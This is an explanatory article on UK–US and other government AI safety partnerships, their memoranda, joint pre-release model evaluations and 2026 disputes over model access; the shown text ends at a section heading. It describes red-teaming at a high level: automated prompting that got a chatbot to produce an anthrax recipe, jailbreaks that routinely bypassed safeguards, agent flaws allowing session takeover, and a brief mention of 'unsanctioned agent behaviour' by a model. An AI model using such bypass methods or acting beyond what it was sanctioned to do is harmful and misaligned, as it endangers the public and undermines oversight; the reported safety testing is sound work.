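# Bilateral AI safety partnerships between national governments

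## What a bilateral AI safety partnership is

A bilateral AI safety partnership is an agreement between two national governments that their AI safety institutes will work together. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. In a typical partnership, the two institutes exchange information, test some models jointly and do research together. The governments set out what each side intends to do in a short document, most often a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which is normally not legally binding. The UK and the US signed an MoU on 1 April 2024, and other pairs of governments have followed.

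Everything in such a partnership runs through the institutes, and these are young bodies of very unequal size.

### Where the institutes came from

The UK's AI Safety Institute was the model for those in other countries. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus government work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

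*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a group. All are technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They do research, help to develop standards and cooperate with other governments and with industry, and testing is central to all of this work.

The bodies that came next fit the description less neatly. Singapore gave the job to an existing organisation, its Digital Trust Centre. Canada and France started institutes, but little about them was public at the time. The European Union's AI Office tests models but also regulates the Union's whole AI market, which makes it a very different sort of partner. By 2026 the list had grown to include Australia, India and China, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried. Such lists need some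 care because the Chinese AI Safety Network that Araujo and colleagues looked at in 2024 appeared to have little government involvement.

Funding and staffing vary as much as mandates do. The UK institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, The Indian Express reported. The American body gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Each country has something to gain from the other, since the US is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the UK has fewer developers but a much larger testing body.

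### What an evaluation is, and why early access matters

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are protections that developers add to stop people from misusing a model. For example, a chatbot with working safeguards will refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon. An evaluator tests this by posing as someone who wants those instructions.

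The Indian Express described one such session at the UK institute. Four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a lethal anthrax mixture, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

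Other evaluations measure what models can do. The institute has tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

Evaluators can do some of this work on publicly available models, but they learn more, and their findings are more useful, if they get access earlier. If the institute finds a fault before release, the developer can repair it before anyone exploits it. Early access can also mean access to a different version of the model. When a model refuses a request, evaluators learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not what it could do without them. To measure dangerous abilities, they need a copy with the safeguards reduced or removed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing body,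 CAISI, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide such copies. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

No institute can insist on any of this. The UK institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. In the US, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government 30 days of access before release; earlier drafts had set 90, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts worry this closeness could affect its impartiality.

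### Two layers of agreement

News coverage and official announcements use "agreement" and "partnership" for two different arrangements, and a government can have either without the other. The first is a memorandum between governments, which organises cooperation between their institutes. The second is a developer agreement, under which an AI company voluntarily gives an institute access to its models.

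A memorandum between governments cannot replace an agreement with a developer, as the case of Claude Mythos shows. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model but declined to release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Indian Express, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Canada also has an institute and has had a partnership with the UK on the science of AI safety since May 2024, but that partnership did not give Canadian evaluators access to Mythos. Anthropic owned the model, the UK's signature created no agreement between Anthropic and Canada, and the UK had no right to pass the model on.

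A memorandum can still help the partner that lacks access. The institutes can design a test together and have the one with access run it, or the tester can pass on results as far as its arrangement with the company allows. The UK–US memorandum allows for this limit. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), ministers said that the two institutes would share information in accordance with national law "and contracts", and that they intended to run at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model", which both institutes can use without special permission from its maker.

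A government's agreement with an AI developer also doesn't automatically extend to the government's foreign partners. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (see also Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). They cover tests before and after release, allow work in classified settings and let evaluators from across the US government take part. The announcement does not provide for evaluators from an allied institute. A foreign partner would need its own agreement with the company or the company's consent to take part.

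The labels add to the confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has a "research MOU" with Google DeepMind, so the same abbreviation covers deals with companies and with foreign states. In February 2025, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, mainly about using AI in public services and scientific research. That agreement came from a different unit of government, but the press release announcing it also included news about the institute.

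### How a memorandum differs from a treaty

Unlike a treaty, the kind of memorandum of understanding (MoU) that institutes work under creates no obligations under international law. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) tells its officials that an instrument below treaty status expresses a political commitment, creates no legal rights or obligations by itself, and stays outside the country's treaty-making process. The Inner Temple Library in London similarly defines an MoU as an informal record of an arrangement, without legal force, on matters that states consider unsuitable for a treaty.

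Drafters mark the difference through their choice of words. Council of Europe material on such instruments pairs the vocabulary of treaties with the wording that a non-binding text should use instead:

| In a treaty | In a non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| parties | participants |
| obligations | commitments |
| rights | benefits |
| mutually agreed | jointly decided |
| enter into force | come into operation, come into effect |

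The same guidance tells drafters to avoid "agreement" as a title, although ministers and journalists still call these documents agreements in the everyday sense. Britain uses "memorandum of understanding" or "arrangement" for non-binding texts, but some states avoid "memorandum of understanding" and some also use it for binding texts. The title alone therefore doesn't show whether a text is binding, and one has to read the verbs. The British summary of the UK–US memorandum introduces the planned joint activities with "we intend to", and one of them is to "explore" staff exchanges, which a single meeting could satisfy.

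A memorandum needs no ratification, so a legislature does not normally vote on it. If one government does less than it said it would, the other can complain or do less in return, but it cannot go to a tribunal or impose a penalty, because there has been no breach of international law. A government can leave simply by writing to its partner or letting the work lapse.

A large part of the appeal of these partnerships is that they are not legally binding. The UK and the US signed their memorandum five months after announcing their institutes, when neither could have known in detail what it would be testing two years later. A binding text would have taken longer and might have committed them to methods that soon became outdated. The drawback is that the arrangement lasts only as long as both governments want it, and a change of minister or political mood can end the cooperation in practice without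 anyone formally ending the agreement.

These documents are also hard for outsiders to check because the public often gets a summary instead of the signed text. On 16 April 2024, about two weeks after the UK–US memorandum was signed, British ministers gave Parliament its contents as five bullet points in a written statement. Readers can learn from such a summary which subjects the institutes plan to cooperate on, but it is much harder for them to learn how either side may withdraw, who pays, or what happens when a developer's contract forbids an institute from sharing a result.

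### The institutes change their names

Both of the original institutes have since dropped "safety" from their titles, and the two governments explained the change in different ways.

The UK was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, but Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, the government went further in a statement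 to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". It also promised to share the institute's research with allies.

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the American change to 3 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the new name as a break with the past, whereas the British had presented theirs as a clearer label for existing work. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the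 language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also said that the centre would hold AI systems to national security standards.

The centre's tasks changed less than the rhetoric. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same", since it would still test models and work with industry through voluntary agreements with developers. The department also told the centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An institute in another country may therefore work on a joint test with a body that also has instructions to resist that country's rules. The centre can do both, at least while the partner government regulates little.

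The American centre received its third name in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in late September President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", on the ground that the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". By 12 October, when a Reuters story about it appeared, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeat the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

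The centre's condition probably matters more to its partners than its name. ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to the White House informally. Foreign institutes that used to read American results on a public website now have to rely on what the centre chooses to share privately.

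### The agreements in order of date

- **1 April 2024:** the UK and the US sign a memorandum of understanding between their institutes.
- **20 May 2024:** the UK and Canada publish a partnership on the science of AI safety.
- **2024:** the UK and Singapore conclude a memorandum of cooperation, a variant name for the same kind of document.
- **2025:** the UK institute reaches an agreement with INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security.
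- **2025:** the UK and the US conclude a broader technology deal.
- **2026:** several middle powers, meaning influential states other than the US and China, make agreements with one another.
- **2026:** the US and China open a channel on AI safety.

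## UK and US: the 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed the first memorandum on 1 April 2024. The two institutes jointly tested two new American models in late 2024, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on security in 2025, and published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July 2026. Only part of the memorandum's wording is public, so the public can't fully tell how much of this work the governments had promised.

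### The clauses, and which of them outsiders can check

The UK government's short note *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), published the day after the signing, is the fullest public account of the memorandum, but it covers only the "key elements". Three other official texts add little: the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, a brief notice from the UK institute (AISI), and the ministers' statement to the UK Parliament. None of the four reproduces the memorandum, and neither government appears to have published it since, though a copy could exist among papers deposited in Parliament or in a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

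The note first sets out a general aim, an "interoperable" programme of work. In practice, that would mean each institute could run the other's tests and understand its results. The note then lists five specific intentions.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. Outsiders can check part of this, because the institutes' technical reports describe the software behind each test. According to their report on OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the US institute adapted two public sets of test problems to run on Inspect, an evaluation platform that the UK institute built and released as open-source software in April 2024. Both institutes also used the same basic design for AI agents, meaning models that operate software tools and work through a task in steps. This is the best public evidence of interoperability,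 but it is fairly modest, since anyone can download Inspect.

The institutes also intend to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is the most precise promise in the note, and outsiders can check it if the institutes publish the result.

The clause on joint research sets two goals. The first is to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which should produce papers. The second is to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment", which roughly means bringing the two countries' policies on AI and society closer together. The American centre's 2025 instruction to resist foreign regulation is in tension with this second goal, but the goal is too vague for anyone to measure progress or show that the Americans had breached it.

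The official texts differ on how much the governments had promised on staff exchanges. The British note says the institutes will "explore" personnel exchanges. The American press release lists "expert personnel exchanges" in its subheading, but the body says only that the institutes will explore them. The UK institute's own notice made the strongest claim, that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers".

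The remaining intention is to share information across all of the institutes' work, as far as national law and contracts permit. Outsiders mostly can't check this, because both the information and the contracts are private. In one early public example, Anthropic reported that the UK institute had tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. This appeared in the model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a new model) when Anthropic released the model in June 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes the passage and argues that the UK institute probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Even so, the US institute was receiving results on an unreleased model about two months before it announced its own agreement with Anthropic.

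The UK institute's notice also listed an intention to "share model access", which the government's summary does not mention. The signed text may contain such a clause, or the notice may have been loosely worded.

The partners also intend to build similar collaborations with other countries and to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. New partnerships are easy to check because governments like to announce them. The UK signed one with Canada seven weeks after the memorandum. The partners' joint influence on a particular standard is much harder to trace.

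### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

By February 2024, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. The US institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), the agreements gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to work with the UK institute on recommendations to the companies.

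The first published joint test came out of these separate arrangements. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under the same name as the June model, on 22 October 2024. Before the release, both institutes had tested it during what they described as a limited period of access and had given Anthropic their initial findings. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

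The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers four domains: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might hold the model back, and corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set. These corrections matter because real users have months to learn how to get the best out of a model, and an evaluator who mistakes a formatting error for a lack of ability will underestimate the model.

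Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the testing as "parallel".

The two institutes divided the work most clearly in the cyber domain. The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 its own. The answers to the private challenges can't have been in the model's training data. British experts graded each challenge by the skill it demands, from "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer with little knowledge of security) through "cybersecurity apprentice" (one to three years in the profession) to practitioner and expert. Both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

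In biology, only the American results are public. The US institute gave the model multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. The model did worse than human experts on planning molecular cloning, on laboratory protocols and on reading scientific figures. It was about level with them on reading tables and, when given software for analysing sequences, slightly better on questions about DNA and proteins. The UK institute also tested biology but withheld its findings. A few days earlier, its leaders Ilott and Leung had written in *Our First Year* that the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

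The findings on safeguards were the least reassuring. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute used public and private ones and found that it could routinely do the same. This is the firmest result of the exercise because two teams reached it with different sets of jailbreaks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems, and that a developer may have further protections outside the model.

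### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their joint report on it on 18 December. As before, they had access for a limited period and shared initial findings with OpenAI before release. They tested the model's capabilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but this time did not test its safeguards.

The testers received a different version from the one the public later used. It lacked some of the planned protections and had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. They rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

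According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped with the cyber tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber specialists read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on how realistic the challenges were, which an automatic score doesn't measure.

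The UK institute again withheld its biology findings. The US institute found that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, and that it did better with software tools than without them, mainly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences. The institute also rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions so that the models had to produce their own answers. Scores generally fell for o1 and the other models, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the earlier scores. The US institute remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk, because no laboratory study had yet shown whether such models help people do biological work.

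OpenAI only briefly mentioned the joint tests in o1's system card, its equivalent of a model card. It said that both institutes had evaluated the model and that the card did not include their evaluations.

### What the numbers can bear

The table gives the main scores from both exercises. In the Claude exercise, the institutes compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although not every test used all three. For the o1 exercise, they added the upgraded Claude as a comparison model.

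| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
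| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. The American test used 40 public hacking challenges, so the upgraded Claude's score of 32.5% against 35% is a difference of one challenge. The British test in the first exercise included 14 apprentice-level challenges, so Claude's lead of 36% to 29% is also a difference of one.

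The result for o1 on the public challenges is stronger. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three more, all in cryptography. Because all the models faced the same challenges, this count is more informative than the percentages, which have margins of error of about eight points either way. Overall, NIST judged that o1 performed about as well as the other models except in cryptography.

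A bigger problem is that the two reports give different scores for the same model. The upgraded Claude was the subject of the November report and a comparison model in the December report on o1, so its scores should be similar. On the British apprentice-level challenges, its score rose from 36% to 46%, while the number of challenges fell from 14 to 13. On the American machine-learning test, it scored 57% in November, but no comparison model scored above 49% in December. The institutes may have changed some tasks or the scoring in between, and the first exercise used a pre-release copy of the model. The o1 report also gives o1's own apprentice-level score as 46% in the opening list of findings but 36% in the results section, and NIST's summary gives 36%. A shared approach to evaluations should eventually produce consistent scores from one month to the next, but the institutes had not achieved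 this in late 2024.

The institutes disclosed most of the tests' weaknesses. In both reports, they warn that the results do not show whether a model is safe or fit to release, and that comparisons between models are only an aid to interpretation. In the first exercise, the testers had tuned their agents for Claude, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with more money might get better results from the same model. The UK institute had only a few challenges above apprentice level and none that required the skill of a state-backed hacking group, and it wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

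NIST's summaries of the two exercises do not mention any changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the findings, though the companies may have made some privately.

### Security work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a different kind of work with the two institutes, the American one having by then become CAISI. The institutes had attacked the companies' safeguards and products to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, and the companies had fixed the weaknesses found.

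OpenAI describes the two bodies' work separately. CAISI looked at the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and browse websites on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system was built, and it attacked the product after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but further work showed otherwise, and its test attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

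The UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The work started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforces its rules against misuse, and others to further train its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content.

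OpenAI gave no repair times for the biological safeguards, so the one-business-day repair time applies only to CAISI's finding. The difference is unsurprising, because a software flaw often has a definite fix, while a filter that misses some harmful requests needs new training and then new tests.

The UK institute had far deeper access than in 2024. It could use unreleased versions of the safeguards and versions of the models that do not refuse requests. It could also read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. OpenAI pointed out that a real attacker would have none of this access, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find from outside. According to OpenAI, the UK institute believed the safeguards became substantially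 stronger over these months. By the end, anyone looking for a general way around them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before they found one.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a single defence, its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and block jailbreaks. It describes five kinds of weakness or attack, all ways to get harmful requests or answers past the filters. Both bodies tested several versions of the classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them a range of models from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the defence worked, and the classifiers' scores as the tests ran. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods. Anthropic patched some individual weaknesses. In one case it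 decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of problem. The company did not state which body found each weakness or how long any repair took.

The public accounts don't give enough detail to tell how much of this the two governments did together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research and evaluations as "completed in partnership with" the UK institute. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents the work as evidence of the value of the UK–US partnership. But each body worked on a different subject with OpenAI, and Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two. The partnership may have consisted of dividing up the subjects and sharing findings, which would still be useful. A later section considers whether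 the repairs depended on the memorandum.

All of these accounts come from the companies, which wanted to look responsive, and the institutes, which wanted to look useful. Press coverage such as CyberScoop's relied on them for its details. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a customer's session, so the reports of weaknesses are more credible than the claims about how strong the safeguards were afterwards.

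### Which promises the partners kept

Neither of the late-2024 tests fulfilled the promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model, because the public could not yet use either model. Testing unreleased models was in one sense harder, since the institutes needed the developers' permission. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK institute had conducted "several joint testing exercises" with the US government since April, but only two joint reports from that year are public. Some exercises therefore probably went unpublished, and one of them could have fulfilled the promise by using a public model.

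Excluding exercises with many other countries' institutes, the first published test that clearly fits the clause came in July 2026, some 27 months after the signing. It assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run it on their own machines, by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so an early warning about what the model can do is more useful than a late one, even when the testers can't stop publication.

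The assessment covered only cyber capabilities. In one part, evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated corporate network, and it completed all 32 steps of the UK institute's simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target. The evaluators concluded that the model could attack small and weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

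Another part tested whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 never fully managed this, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. CAISI also analyzed how Chinese and American models had developed since early 2025 and found that both had improved but the Chinese models were still behind. Moonshot later released the weights.

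There is no public sign that the institutes exchanged staff. Ilott and Leung's review of the UK institute's first year mentions the joint tests and shared work on classifying risks, but not an exchange, and the joint reports refer only to staff "at both institutes". In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which put British staff close to the American developers but not inside the US institute. An informal secondment could easily have gone unannounced, and the promise was only to explore exchanges.

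The Kimi K3 assessment also seems to be the latest joint output. It is the only 2026 item on AISI's online list of posts, as of 26 October, that the institute presents as joint work with CAISI, and the list has no joint pre-deployment report after the one on o1. AISI has published its evaluations of the newest American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, under its own name. Kimi K3 was already publicly available, whereas access to unreleased American models still depends on the companies. In September 2026, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

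## UK and US: the 2025 technology deal and the 2026 dispute over model access

The Biden administration signed the 2024 memorandum, and the Trump administration inherited it in January 2025. In September 2025 the new administration included the two institutes in a much larger technology package, linked it to a trade deal, and froze the package three months later. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them.

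### What the Technology Prosperity Deal promised the institutes

The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. It is another non-binding memorandum, but this time the White House has published the full text, as *Memorandum of Understanding*. It covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology and some smaller subjects. The institutes appear in the last of eight items on AI, after space research, exports of chips and data centres, and training for workers.

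That item gives the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement) for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent. The White House fact sheet *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claims that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

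The 2025 deal changes the partnership's focus more clearly than it strengthens it. As far as is publicly known, the 2024 memorandum promised a joint test and a broad exchange of information. The 2025 text mentions neither, though either could count as a way of understanding models better. It makes a firmer commitment to staff exchanges, which the governments had earlier promised only to "explore". The AI section doesn't use the word "safety", though the text uses it for nuclear power, and doesn't cover access to unreleased models.

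Most of the memorandum's legal terms are ordinary for a document of this kind. It commits no money, and either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two agree on another date. Unusually, the memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade arrangement the two countries had reached in May 2025. On paper, cooperation between the two testing bodies therefore depended on talks about tariffs and farm products.

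The text also states that it does not alter existing agreements between the two governments. If "agreements" includes non-binding documents, the 2024 memorandum continued unchanged.

### The suspension and the partial restart

On 16 December 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the technology deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. A US statement quoted in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) cited the memorandum's Section III, which contains the trade condition.

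Officials told Reuters that Washington was worried about British digital regulation and food standards, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). None of the American complaints concerned AI testing. The British chancellor had also just confirmed that the government would keep its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. The tax raises roughly £800 million a year from American technology companies, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. In the same article, an unnamed British official called the suspension "hardball negotiating". In public the British government said only that it looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible.

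In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the deal was tentatively restarting. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* carried Reuters' summary of the article, which mentions talks on civil nuclear power and a joint summit on fusion. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story. *СМИ* (2026), a longer account by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the newspaper as reporting that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing. However, British officials had opened talks on technology with Kratsios.

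Trade pressure returned in the summer. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, reported that Britain became willing to reconsider the tax after the US administration threatened 100% tariffs and insisted the threat was "not a bluff". At the end of October, Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, still described the revival as partial, with no settlement on the tax or on Britain's online safety rules. By then companies had also abandoned some of the £31 billion of investments announced with the deal.

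The clause on the institutes may therefore never have taken effect. The institutes continued their work, publishing the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven months into the suspension. That work did not need the technology deal. It may have rested on the 2024 memorandum or simply on the habit of cooperating.

### The access dispute and the evidence for each step

Access to new American models depends on the companies that make them, and during 2026 it came to depend on the White House as well. Some of the events are on the public record, while others are known only from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists.

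| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tests Claude Mythos Preview | Published findings |
| 12 June | The US orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models | Statements by Anthropic |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access | Anthropic's announcement and AISI's letter to Parliament |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two unnamed people, then an unnamed British official |
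| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | Newspaper report, with no immediate comment from the White House or the companies |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says AISI is testing the newest models | Statement on the record |

### April to August: early access and the first American restrictions

Early access let the British government test Mythos Preview itself in April, so it did not have to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, ministers told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". AISI also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

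The first American restriction came two months later, on 12 June, when the US government, citing national security, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. The two share an underlying model, but Fable is for the general public, and Mythos has some safeguards lifted. According to the Financial Times, as retold in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the government acted after finding a jailbreak, and similar controls had applied to foreign employees of American AI companies. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

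Four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. A peer replied that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister's statement covered only past access and did not settle whether British testers, who are foreign nationals under American law, could keep using the models while the order stood. They had worked with Mythos 5 at some point, since in the summer AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the model.

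On 26 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, to some "trusted" American organisations. On the same day OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described this as part of an unprecedented vetting of AI products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to more safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". According to TechCentral, the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June executive order gives the government access to a model before the developer's trusted partners. TechCentral does not mention a place for allied testing bodies in this sequence.

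In August, before the British government had lost access to any models, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest ones.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the institute's letter

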